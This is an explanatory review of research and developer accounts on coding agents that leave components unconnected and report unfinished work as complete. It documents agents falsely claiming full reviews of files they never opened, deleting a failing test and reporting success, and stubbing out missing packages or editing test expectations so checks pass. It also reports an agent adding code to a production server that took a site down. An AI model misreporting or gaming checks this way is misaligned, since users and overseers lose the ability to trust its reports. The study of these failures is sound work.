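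The models reviewing the submissions were right 53% of the time, while a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong submissions and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra was far stricter but no better at telling correct submissions from wrong ones, accepting 40% of the wrong submissions and rejecting 58% of the correct ones. In matched pairs, even Opus 5.5 accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one only 19% of the time.

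The three GPT models were also much more lenient with their own work, even with the author's name removed. They accepted between 68% and 82% of their own wrong submissions but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Whatever led a model to submit wrong code as finished seems to have also led it to accept that code on review.

These reviews covered all types of mistakes, many of them probably subtler than a missing function call. A reviewer told specifically to trace the new function back to an entry point might do better at that one task. The experiment shows only that a general request to judge the work doesn't make up for the missing check.

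### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta then tested a minimal hint. Whenever hidden tests failed after a request, they gave the agent one more round in a new conversation, with the same specification and a message saying that external verification had failed, but not what was wrong.

Sending agents a message that they had failed raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6-sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for seven of the ten models it was too large to be chance. By the end of the next request, agents had repaired between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests without the message and between 28% and 60% with it. In a related test, starting a new conversation without the message did not help, so the agents benefited from learning that they had failed and not just from a second look at the code.

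With the extra round, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point also rose by 3 to 9 points, because an agent that doesn't know what is wrong may change something that was right. The message came from a grader that used hidden tests and never raised a false alarm. When the researchers also sent the message after some successful requests, the needless repairs broke a working test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases, depending on the model and how frequent the false alarms were.

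Adding detail to the message helped more than repeating it. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of its failures after one round of the bare message, 29% after four rounds, and 45% after one round when the message also named the failing tests. This kind of hint seems well suited to unconnected components. For example, a shop owner who orders goods worth 120 and writes back "the Pay button still charges 120" has identified the path that lacks the discount, which the agent's own tests did not do.

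### When the agent knows what is missing

In BOBA-Bench, all the code for a request belongs to one project, but connections are easier to leave out when they cross between projects. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark of 120 real features and bug fixes that each required changes in two or three repositories (separately stored codebases). An agent could read and edit all of these repositories, and it succeeded only if every repository that needed a change passed its hidden tests. The best of seven combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI, completed 42.5% of the tasks.

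In one of its failures, the agent built a component but never connected it. The task required code for the game engine Godot to use a new interface in a second repository, Native. The agent stated that the fault lay in the Godot code that makes the call. It then built and tested the new interface in Native but left the Godot code unchanged. All 11 new tests in Native passed, but the only new test in Godot failed.

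This agent noticed where the problem was but did not write the connection. Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models. On a task involving the code formatter Prettier and a parser for YAML files, DeepSeek V4 Pro planned early on to change both repositories, but made 769 model requests without ever touching Prettier. Gemini 3.8 Flash finished its work on a repository called Graphon, then investigated a second one, Dify, but delivered no changes there.

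Correct but unreached code accounted for a small part of the failures. Of the 69 tasks that GPT-5.6-sol failed in Codex CLI, the researchers found only two in which the agent recognised a necessary change but did not deliver it. In 26, it did not realise that some change was needed, and in 41 it edited every repository but got something wrong. Gemini recognised work and left it undone in 56 of its 107 failures. In 46 of those, it was still investigating or planning when it stopped, so it had no finished component to connect. That leaves about ten failures in which it might have had one.

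In 48 of the 69 failures in the same study, at least one repository passed all its new tests while another did not. This larger figure mixes components that have no caller with failures in parallel jobs. In one parallel job, the agent added a feature to an error-reporting library for the language Go and forgot the Python and Ruby versions. The Go version works and people can use it, so nothing there is unconnected. Parallel jobs make up 24 of the 120 tasks, and in the other 96 one repository depends on something that another provides.

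An agent can also edit every repository and still leave the connection incomplete. One task required the build system for the Rust programming language to adopt a feature of Cargo, Rust's package manager. Claude Opus 5 changed both repositories but treated the script `bootstrap.py` as a separate matter and did not change it. Cargo passed its tests, but Rust failed. This resembles the BOBA-Bench cases in which an agent connects a feature to one path through the program but misses the path that the tests use.

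The agent could often do the work it had omitted. For 89 of the tasks, Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6-sol a separate run for each repository, with the same prompt. It completed 12 of the 20 repositories that it had left untouched in the combined run, but only 5 of the 53 that it had edited without success. Forgetting a repository and being unable to fix it are therefore different problems, and narrowing the agent's attention mainly helps with forgetting. However, separate runs used three times as many requests and completed slightly fewer tasks overall, partly because the agent could no longer consult the other repository.

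### A check that nothing invokes

The closest match outside benchmarks is a case study, *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, August 2026). Claude Code moved 12 features of a business system for shopping malls from Visual Basic 6, a discontinued language, to C#, doing each feature in a single pass without human feedback. The first author, who maintains the old system, had listed 331 of its business rules and database operations and then looked for each one in the new version. The agent had reproduced 231 of them.

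One of the rules prevented users from registering the same mobile device twice by comparing IMEIs, the serial numbers that identify phones. The agent rewrote this check correctly but put it at a separate web address. Neither the code that creates a device nor the code that updates one calls that address, so the new system will save a duplicate without giving an error.

This case shows that reachable code may still not run when it is needed. A web route is an entry point, so a call graph that starts from every route would show the IMEI check as reachable, and someone could visit the address and watch it work. But the old system ran the check whenever a user saved a device, while the new one runs it only if a person or another program requests that route.

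Alves and colleagues also had a second software engineer judge the 160 business rules independently. The first author counted the unconnected IMEI check as a failure, while the second engineer counted it as equivalent to the original. The two disagreed on only 11 rules, most of which the agent had either written without connecting them or implemented too narrowly. Evidently, an experienced human reader can accept a correct function as implemented even when it is unconnected.

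The study's "missing module integration" category covers 10 of the 100 items that the agent failed to reproduce. In these, the agent never wrote the instructions that connect a feature to another part of the system. In the old purchasing module, for example, saving a request could send an email to the managers who had to approve it. The new version saves the request and sends nothing. As in the shop, a call from one part of the program to another is missing, but here there may be no finished email component to call. The category is therefore not a count of finished code left unconnected. Another 42 items belonged to neighbouring modules that the agent did not migrate at all. Most of the failures thus involved absent code, and only a small, disputed share involved code that was present but unconnected.

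### Agents that rebuild what they already have

An existing component can also go unused because a later agent writes its own version. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, agents received a finished library and were told to keep each program a "thin adapter" over it. They used the library but still rewrote functions it already contained, whether human experts or other agents had written the library.

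The test results did not reveal this. Agents with a library passed between 84.1% and 86.6% of the tests, and agents without one passed 86.4%. The benchmark could detect the difference only by measuring the programs' length and complexity.

The researchers examined a sample of programs with excess code and attributed 64% of the cases to libraries that were rigid or hard to use, and only 14% to libraries that lacked the necessary function. This fits the pattern in the Microsoft table experiment, where agents tended to duplicate the parts that took the most work to connect. In tests with one model, a more prescriptive prompt mainly increased its use of the library, while more reasoning effort mainly made its programs more correct.

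As with other duplication, the original may still be in use, so the study is better evidence of why agents avoid connecting components than of how often a component has no effect.

### Why unused imports are a poor substitute

Counts of unused variables and imports would reveal little about unconnected components, although they are much easier to collect than any of these figures and could be used to compare human and AI code. An unused import is a line that makes outside code available to a file that never mentions it, and most are harmless leftovers from editing. In the simplest version of the shop example, the agent never imported `apply_discount()` into `checkout.py`, so there is no unused import or variable to find. A checker that looks at one file at a time would not flag the function itself, since some other file might call it.

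An unused import can occasionally be a clue, for instance if the agent had added the import to `checkout.py` and then forgotten to change the line that charges the card. But a project could have hundreds of unused imports even though every feature is connected, and the discount could be missing from a project that has none.

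## What do developers find in real projects?

Developers who write about failures in their own projects can often explain why a component was never connected, because they know what they asked for, how they divided the work and how they found the gap. Benchmarks record whether a hidden test passed, but they rarely show why the connection was missing.

### How dividing a job can leave out the connection

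SAM is an open-source platform that runs coding agents on a user's own cloud servers. Raph, who runs the project, has agents write most of the code. In *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*, Raph describes how SAM's main feature failed.

The feature was supposed to let a user type a task into a chat box and leave. SAM would set up a server, start Claude Code on it and give it the task. In a manual version that already worked, a person opened a workspace in the browser and chatted with the agent. For the automatic version, agents wrote eight pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review), each with its own scope and tests, and an automated reviewer checked every one.

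On 28 February, Raph submitted the first real task. SAM set up the server, prepared the workspace and marked the task as in progress. Then nothing happened, and the logs showed no errors. About thirty minutes later, Raph opened the workspace and found Claude Code waiting for its first message. In simplified form, the code had two routes:

```text
Manual:     browser connects -> start Claude Code -> person types the task
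Automatic:  set up server -> prepare workspace -> register session -> (end)
```

The code that starts Claude Code worked, but it ran only when a browser connected, so Raph's own visit to the workspace probably started the agent. The automatic route called `createAgentSessionOnNode()`, which, despite its name, only made the server store a record of a session. The IMEI check in the shopping-mall system similarly worked from one entry point but not from the one that mattered.

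Raph traces the gap to the project's documents. The specification required the task description to become "the first user-role message in that session". SAM saved the description as a message for the chat page to display, but no requirement covered sending it to Claude Code. A second document mapped the whole process and included the line "Task description is the initial prompt". This line described a plan, but everyone who worked from the document took it as a description of what the code already did, and nobody checked. The specification also assumed that the older system could start an agent unattended, but that system had the same gap.

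When the work was divided into tasks, none of them included the missing step. The orchestration task ended with the request to create a session, on the assumption that the server program would do the rest. The task for the server program only formalised what that program already did. The chat task stored the description for the browser, and the frontend task displayed messages, both on the assumption that some other part delivered the prompt.

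The project fixed the problem by adding a way to start Claude Code with the task as its first prompt, and making the orchestrator use it. The fix took about 629 lines in 17 files, whereas the shop was missing only one line. The 828 tests are less relevant than they sound because they cover only the frontend, and the gap was between the orchestrator and the program on the server.

UpSquad's *Retrospective* (2026), an internal review from April, lists six gaps found across 20 pull requests. UpSquad's software runs AI agents and asks people to approve some of their actions. The company's code writer and reviewer were evidently agents too, since their instructions are in the folder where Claude Code looks for agent definitions.

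One of the six gaps involved a component that checked whether an action needed approval. It passed its unit tests, but no production code called it, so actions that required approval would have gone ahead without it. In another, the code for handling links in approval emails existed, but no web route led to it. A third component was called, but with an empty value in place of the object that resumes paused work, so the work would have stayed paused even after a person approved it.

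As in SAM, the way UpSquad divided the work contributed to the missing connections. Each design document covered one part and left a "seam" for the next, and the writing agent stayed within the document's scope. The document for the approval rules required a connection to the request service but did not mention that the startup code had to create the component first. The agent sometimes reported that it had left a seam for the next part. That was accurate, unlike the shop agent's claim that the discount was in place, but neither the agent nor its reviewer recognised the seam as a problem.

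The reviewing agent found most of the gaps by searching the production code for callers. Stricter general reviewing had not been enough, because after the first gap three later parts of the project had the same fault. When the writing agent had to list production callers in its own report, it found a stub it had left in place. In BOBA-Bench, agents asked for a general review did little better than chance, so UpSquad's experience is modest evidence that a specific instruction to look for callers helps. But the retrospective covers only the gaps that reviews caught, so it can't show how many they missed.

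Connections can also break after they are made. *Check what your agent actually receives* (Sarajčić, 2026) reports that only one of 31 rules written for the agents in a code-generation system reached them. A rewritten build loop no longer passed on the agents' role names, which the system needed to load most of the rules. Separately, a Markdown formatter had added a backslash to an import path. Two documents still described the old arrangement. There is also no error message when a model never receives a rule.

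### Interface parts that never reached the user

The argument that each agent did its assigned part is weaker for Octomind, a company that sells agent-powered software for testing websites, than for SAM and UpSquad. Röthlingshöfer's *Why agents DO NOT write most of our code* describes a week in which two developers tried to build one feature entirely with AI. The feature would let customers copy a test and edit the copy for one branch of their code without changing the original.

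Röthlingshöfer wrote a detailed brief, and the agent produced a plan with 11 steps. When it finished, it reported, "The feature should now work correctly!" and said that the button for copying a test should be functional. Nothing it had built worked on the development server, even though the agent had been able to use that server itself. Among other faults, it had written a React component for the new buttons but never added it to the existing interface.

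Several rounds of correction followed, including a reminder that the agent had not used the new button, and the result was a 2,000-line pull request that needed rework almost everywhere. The agent had also skipped a required step after changing the database and left parts of its plan undone, so displaying the button would probably not have made the feature work.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes smaller versions of the same mistake. The study examined real conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported.

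In one conversation, an agent reported that it had added a tooltip in "7 locations". It created a shared tooltip component, and in one chart's file it added an import and some explanatory text. But it never added the tooltip to the chart's button, so a user who pointed at the button would see nothing new. Here, the unused import was a clue to the missing connection.

Another agent had to replace a text field with a dropdown list of domains. It updated a form and the backend, ran a successful build and reported that all changes were in place. But the page also had separate inline controls for adding and editing entries, which still used text fields.

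A third agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. But the interface always sent its own limit of 100, which overrode the new default. The change therefore had no effect on the user's search, even though the program did run the code the agent had edited.

Yang and colleagues classify the tooltip claim as a misreported action and the other two claims as overstated success. Both categories also include other kinds of false claims, so readers can't tell from the category totals how many false reports involved missing connections.

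### A login check missing from more than 25 routes

*Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) mainly describes a gap in testing. Meiklejohn had used Claude Code to build a social app for music fans. By March, Claude had written 154 end-to-end tests in 17 files. They covered tournaments, badges, bookmarks and much else, but none filled in the form for a new post and submitted it. Every user of the app posts, and the project instructions required a test for every new behaviour that users would see.

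The posting feature was connected and working, and people were using it. But if a later change had disconnected the form, no test would have failed. Tests of other features needed posts to exist, so a helper function created them by sending data straight to the server instead of through the form.

The app did have a missing connection elsewhere. Claude had built more than 25 server routes that anyone could use without logging in, including routes for posts, comments, profiles and live chat. The app already had middleware (code that runs before a route's own handler) to check logins, but Claude had not applied it to these routes. Meiklejohn noticed the gap and had to change 57 lines in the backend and 56 in the frontend, which broke several other things.

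Meiklejohn then had Claude measure which parts of the server the end-to-end tests executed. The tests covered 42% of the handler code, and 263 functions never ran. These functions may still be connected, since users may reach them in ways that the tests do not. The measurement could also miss the gap that prompted it. The helper function calls the server's posting route, so that route's handler would count as executed even though no test touched the form.

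To collect these figures, Claude added measurement code to the production server when it should have kept that code separate. The code crashed any server built without a special option, and the site went down.

A follow-up, *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026), describes a component that was connected but failed in a way that looks like a missing connection. The app was supposed to mark a concert as live when it began. The program ran the relevant code every minute, but the server lacked time-zone data, so the code skipped every concert without reporting an error. Meiklejohn sorts a log of 64 incidents into five types, such as shipping without testing, but has no type for unconnected code.

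### What the cases have in common

This table compares five of the missing connections.

| Request | What existed | Missing connection | What the agent reported | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run tasks unattended in SAM | Server setup, and code to start Claude Code | Starting the agent and sending it the task | No closing message quoted | First real task |
| Check whether an action needs approval | Component with passing unit tests | Any call from production code | Sometimes noted a seam left for later | Search for callers |
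| Let users copy a test for one branch | React component for the buttons | Placing it in the interface | The feature "should now work" | Trying the development server |
| Add tooltips in several places | Shared tooltip component and an import | Displaying it on one chart's button | Tooltip added there | Developer's challenge |
| Build the server routes of a social app | Login middleware | Applying it to more than 25 routes | No closing message quoted | Developer noticed |

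Only in the copy button and tooltip cases did an agent clearly both leave out a connection and falsely report success. The accounts of SAM and the login check show that the connection was missing but do not quote what the agents told their users. An agent working on SAM could have described its own small task accurately even though the whole feature did not work.

The agent's own tests did not reveal any of these gaps. In SAM, the tests passed and the documents described a complete process, so the feature looked finished. Foojay's *The tests passed. The feature had never worked* (2026) warns that when an AI assistant writes a feature, the same process may also produce its test, example and documentation. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it appears, because one wrong assumption can affect all three.

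Raph expects the objection that missing integration tests are an old problem with little to do with AI, but argues that agents make such gaps more likely because they follow a specification without questioning what it leaves out and write so many tests of individual parts that the whole system looks safe. The case fits that explanation but can't confirm it, since no human team built the same feature from the same documents, and the specification and the division of work could have misled people too.

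### Signs that the problem recurs

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, looked at more projects but in less detail. In a study published in January 2026, it built more than 15 applications using the coding agents and tools Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. The researchers sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, two of which partly concern missing connections. In one, agents failed to connect business rules, such as pricing rules, correctly to the existing application. In the other, agents sometimes failed to carry a change through to every component, and problems of this kind increased as projects gained files.

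The examples given for these two patterns show other faults. In one, an agent miscalculates a 10% discount by applying it to single items instead of the whole cart. In the other, an agent writes its own version of an algorithm that a library already provides. A third pattern includes a closer example. A button was supposed to fetch an AI summary of a journal entry, but the agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so the request failed and the user saw a fixed sentence about having had a good day. The researchers list which tools showed each pattern but not how often it occurred.

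Developers have also written checklists for agents, many of them as skills, which are instruction files that a user can install in a coding agent. *Detect Orphaned Code*, a skill on skills.sh, was written in response to an incident in December 2025 in which 313 lines of unused code passed all of a project's quality checks. It lists "Tests pass but feature doesn't work" as a reason to run the check. One of its examples is a workflow step that was defined in a file but never added to the workflow.

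Two more skills come from a single project. skills.sh's *Completion Check* (2026) tells the agent that infrastructure is finished only when the system actively uses it. skills.sh's *Wiring Verification* (2026) tells it to confirm that a user action can trigger the new code, trace the calls, run an end-to-end test and look for unreachable parts. Smithery's *Wiring Verification*, a version of the same checklist in another directory, gives examples of what can go wrong, including an orchestration layer of more than 500 lines with a gap in its connections, and a function that always selected "general-purpose" without using the list of 18 agent types beside it.

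People rarely write such instructions for a problem they have never met, so the checklists are reasonable evidence that it recurs, but poor evidence of how often. Directories carry copies of the same text, so counting checklists would overstate how many developers discovered the problem independently. The *integration checker* on skills.sh calls unconnected components "the most common class of real-world bugs in AI-generated code" but gives no count. In BOBA-Bench, broken existing behaviour was far more common than unreachable code.

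More general complaints have the same limitation. *The Hidden Cost of Agentic Coding*, from the identity software company Ory, says that agents tend to write code that production never uses, but gives no example. *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes "composition blindness", in which every component passes its checks while the system stays unusable. The writer reports seeing this across several projects but describes none of them in enough detail for a reader to judge the cause.

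### Why these accounts can't give a rate

Developers are more likely to write about a surprising failure than about a function that an agent connected correctly. Some also have a commercial interest. Octomind sells end-to-end testing, which would have exposed most of the gaps described here. Raph, who develops a platform for coding agents, wrote the SAM post largely through exchanges with an agent that also researched the code, so the post's explanation of the failure is partly the agent's work.

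An account from early 2026 may describe a mistake that current models make less often, because in BOBA-Bench the rate of unreachable code fell steeply between Claude models released only months apart. Columbia DAPLab tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, and Röthlingshöfer gives no model version.

Larger collections of real sessions are less biased towards striking stories, but many of their cases still depend on a developer noticing the problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions and counted a problem only when the developer objected. Yang and colleagues drew their examples from the objections that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate reports. If a developer accepted the claim about the tooltip and never pointed at the button, neither study would include the case among these problems or examples. Yang and colleagues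 also checked 435 randomly sampled reports against the agents' records, whether or not a developer had objected, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. That figure includes false or unsupported claims of every kind, so it does not measure how often agents leave components unconnected. Tang and colleagues found that problems declined overall while inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them, which does not necessarily mean that inaccurate reports became more frequent.

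In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) examined every project submitted for a university assignment, so they did not select for failure. Eighteen pairs of students had one week to build an application with coding agents. In 17 of the 18 projects, an automated search flagged code files that no entry point reached through imports. The researchers checked the files by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms. Some, for example, were entry points that a framework runs automatically.

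The exceptions were three projects that contained code generated to meet a 100,000-line requirement. One delivery app had 137,733 lines but used only 742 of them. A student had asked the agent how to reach the target, and the agent had suggested generating code automatically. The unconnected code raised the line count, which was what the student wanted.

Pinto and colleagues were looking for padding, and they searched for unreachable code only at the level of whole files. If the application imported a file but never called its `apply_discount()` function, the search would not flag that function. The student projects may therefore contain unconnected functions that the search missed, but almost all of their unreachable files were harmless or deliberate.

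## Why do agents report unconnected work as finished?

An agent that reports an unconnected component as finished may know that the connection is missing and leave this out of its report. Or it may wrongly believe that the work is complete, because its own tests passed or because its plan included the connection. The user receives the same false report in both cases, but the remedies differ. An instruction to disclose unfinished work could change the report in the first case, but it would do little in the second, because the agent is not aware of anything to disclose until some check exposes the gap.

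"Knowing" here means only that the agent mentions the gap in its reasoning or could state it without looking anything up. It doesn't imply a plan to deceive.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the shop's agent knows that `checkout()` never calls `apply_discount()`. Its reasoning should mention the missing call. In its final message, it might write only that "`apply_discount()` is implemented and passes all four tests", which is true but omits that customers still pay full price. If the user then asks whether the "Pay" button charges the lower price, the agent can immediately answer "no", unless it chooses to lie.

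If the agent is mistaken, its reasoning should go straight from the passing tests to the conclusion that the discount works. It has no reason to choose its words carefully, so it may say plainly that customers now get 10% off. If someone asks about the button, it will either repeat the claim or search the project, find no caller and correct itself.

None of these signs is conclusive. A mistaken agent can happen to write a narrowly worded sentence, and a dishonest one can make a flatly false claim. An agent could notice the gap early and then, after hours of other work, write its summary from the original plan. An admission after a challenge is consistent with either a mistake or dishonesty, unless the record shows whether the agent had to look for the answer.

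In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that should have created them, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only when challenged, and found that it discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had to investigate to find the fault, which suggests that its first report was a mistake.

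The study can't show how often agents admit to false claims, because it only included conversations that contained an admission. Of the 339 false claims that agents admitted to, 69% overstated success, sometimes when the agent had made real edits and the checks had passed, as in the shop example.

### Gaps that agents mention in their own reasoning

Some agents notice a gap in their work and still report success. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a session in which an agent had to update a project's integration tests. It failed to convert one test and deleted it. In its reasoning just before the final message, the agent noted that it had removed a failing test, "but most of the core functionality remains intact". It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick.

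This agent knew about the deleted test, but in its reasoning it had already judged the loss to be minor, so it may not have thought the deletion worth reporting. An agent could leave out a missing connection for the same reason, if it considers one unwritten line in `checkout()` a detail.

Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to look for overselling in real sessions. Overselling was severe in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences.

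Using the same public collection, Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of reports. The size of the difference between the two rates suggests that blatant deception accounts for few of the false claims. The difference is not the share of honest mistakes, though, because a case can count as severe for its consequences alone, and an agent can knowingly leave out something small.

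The Microsoft table experiment offers evidence for both explanations. The GPT agent that planned to implement only what the tests could observe may have known what its library lacked, though a Claude agent with a similar plan connected all four subsystems. Where a subsystem was never used, the same agent had written both the unused service and the demo's copy, so its own record showed which of the two the tests were running. The Claude agent whose library failed 57 tests is evidence for the other explanation, because it had called the library "publishable" in its notes and had never run the browser tests that would have contradicted this.

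Ma and colleagues lean towards honest error as the explanation. They write that the agents are not cheating, and attribute the failure to agents not checking their product as a user would. Their evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the runs ended with the completion report and nobody asked the agents directly whether the demo used the library. An answer from an agent that had just written two versions of the sorting code would have helped show whether its report was an honest error.

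### Agents that claimed to have read files they never opened

A larger experiment measured how agents describe work they have skipped. The agents reviewed files and wrote reports, and none of them had to build or connect a component.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on OverclaimBench, a set of five kinds of review. Three involved code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The other two involved 240 mathematical proofs and 519 planning documents from a software team. The researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Each of the eight proprietary models could fit all the files for any one review in its context window (the amount of text a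 model can take in at once), so those agents did not have to skip files for lack of room.

The researchers used the record of each run to identify which files the agent had opened. They applied a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the record contained even one line found only in that file. Reading by subagents (other agents that handle part of the job) also counted. A judge model then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files.

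This table gives the number of runs with each outcome. Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews and had 40.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
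| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All runs | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (68%). In 80% of those incomplete reviews, they misled the user by claiming a full review or not mentioning the unopened files. The judge assessed each incomplete review eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about how the report was misleading.

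In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payment service's 221 files and told the user that it had read all 221, "not a sample". In one review of the proofs, though, Opus 5 admitted that it had not read 113 files and called them "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Each review contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Whether an agent caught a defect depended largely on what it had read, not on the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and only 2% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (77%), but their users knew the review was partial.

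### Did those agents know?

Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent, so their counts alone can't show whether the agents knew their claims were false. But the agents did not lack the information, because each one's context contained a record of what it had opened. Simple miscounting is also unlikely, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

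The wording of a report is weak evidence of what the agent knew. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, so the sentence looks carefully worded to avoid mentioning that. However, the models differed in how they usually misled. Grok-4.6 mostly left the gap out, while Opus 5 either admitted it or made a false claim. Vague wording may therefore reflect how a model tends to write reports, regardless of what it knows about the particular job.

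A smaller test in the same paper fits the explanation that the agent is mistaken. The researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues offer the interpretation that the model recognised a familiar argument and described what it expected to find. Similarly, an agent that expects a discount feature to include a change to `checkout()` could report that change without having made it.

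The rates in OverclaimBench shouldn't be applied to programming work. The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. An unopened file is also easier to notice than a missing connection, because the agent can compare what it has read with a list of files but has no list of the functions, such as `checkout()`, that need to change.

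### Success claims checked against a database

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied coding agents that had to change data in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps for email, shopping, payments and similar tasks. The agents call the apps' functions, and some then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Automatic tests check whether the apps' data changed as required. Agents had recorded success in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed attempts with a recorded status.

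The models are old, from around the time of GPT-4o. The 76% does not cover every failure, because Advani excluded two agent designs that record success whenever they finish, as well as 3,120 attempts that ended without a status.

The strongest signs of a false report of success were repeated calls that only read data, followed directly by the report. Agents that honestly recorded failure had more often tried several times to make the change. A plausible reason is that a failed attempt produces an error, while a step the agent never takes does not. A missing connection produces no error either, since the shop still runs when `checkout()` ignores the discount.

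Advani also examined 1,730 failures by newer models in tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In 36% of them, the agent's last message claimed an action that had not happened, such as a refund. In 44%, the agent said it could not finish, and the rest were unclear. The share of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's reasoning gave arguments that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had, and then moved on to what to tell the customer. This is close to what we would expect if agents mistakenly believe they have finished.

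False claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% of those in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system independently. Those checks may explain the difference, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one setting allowed them.

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, cites a closer parallel to the shop's four passing tests. In the DeployBench benchmark, agents had to get the software from research papers running. Of 181 failures, 102 occurred because the agent stopped after checks that did not fully test the required task.

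In most cases, agents that report unconnected components as finished seem more likely to be mistaken than to be misleading anyone, although there is little direct evidence. Their unit tests pass, and the missing call causes no error. People make the same mistake with no motive to mislead, as when an experienced engineer accepted the unconnected IMEI check in the shopping-mall system as equivalent to the original. But the agent in the Godot task correctly identified the faulty code and then left it unchanged, so it had at least located the missing work.

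### What developers measure

Anthropic and OpenAI now look for false claims of success in their models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (safety reports that accompany a release) for its Claude 5 models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. These categories are much broader than unconnected components because they cover false claims about any kind of work.

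Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 also acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The main agent may then believe the report it passes on. If one subagent writes the discount function and reports that the discount is done, the main agent could repeat this without having read `checkout()`.

OpenAI has reported a remedy for false claims that its earlier model o3 made about its own actions. The company trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this work, still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. There is no version of GPT-5.6 without such training to compare against, so we can't tell whether the remedy had a smaller effect or none.

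### What makes reports more accurate?

Agents that do more of the work give fewer misleading reports, but they aren't more candid about what they leave undone. Smyth and colleagues ran six of their models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and misleading reports fell from 46% to 31% of all runs. But among incomplete reviews, the share reported misleadingly rose from 81% to 94%.

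Matter tested whether agents would stop and report a problem they could not solve. The agents had to set up small software projects so that the tests would run, but each project needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, such as one on a private server that required a password. The tests could therefore pass only if the agent wrote a fake replacement for the package or altered the tests.

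In the first experiments, the agents ran in two existing harnesses, Repo2Run and SetupX, with no rule against replacing packages. They tried to install the package, failed, and then wrote a stub in almost every run. Both harnesses counted most of these runs as successes. Repo2Run required only that the test runner could load the tests, not that the tests passed. In a separate trial on a real project, an agent in SetupX made up a value for a missing secret key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected value in the test to match.

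These fakes are the reverse of an unconnected component, because the program uses them but they don't do the job. The agents' choice is still relevant because they could either report a gap or produce a sign of success that hid it.

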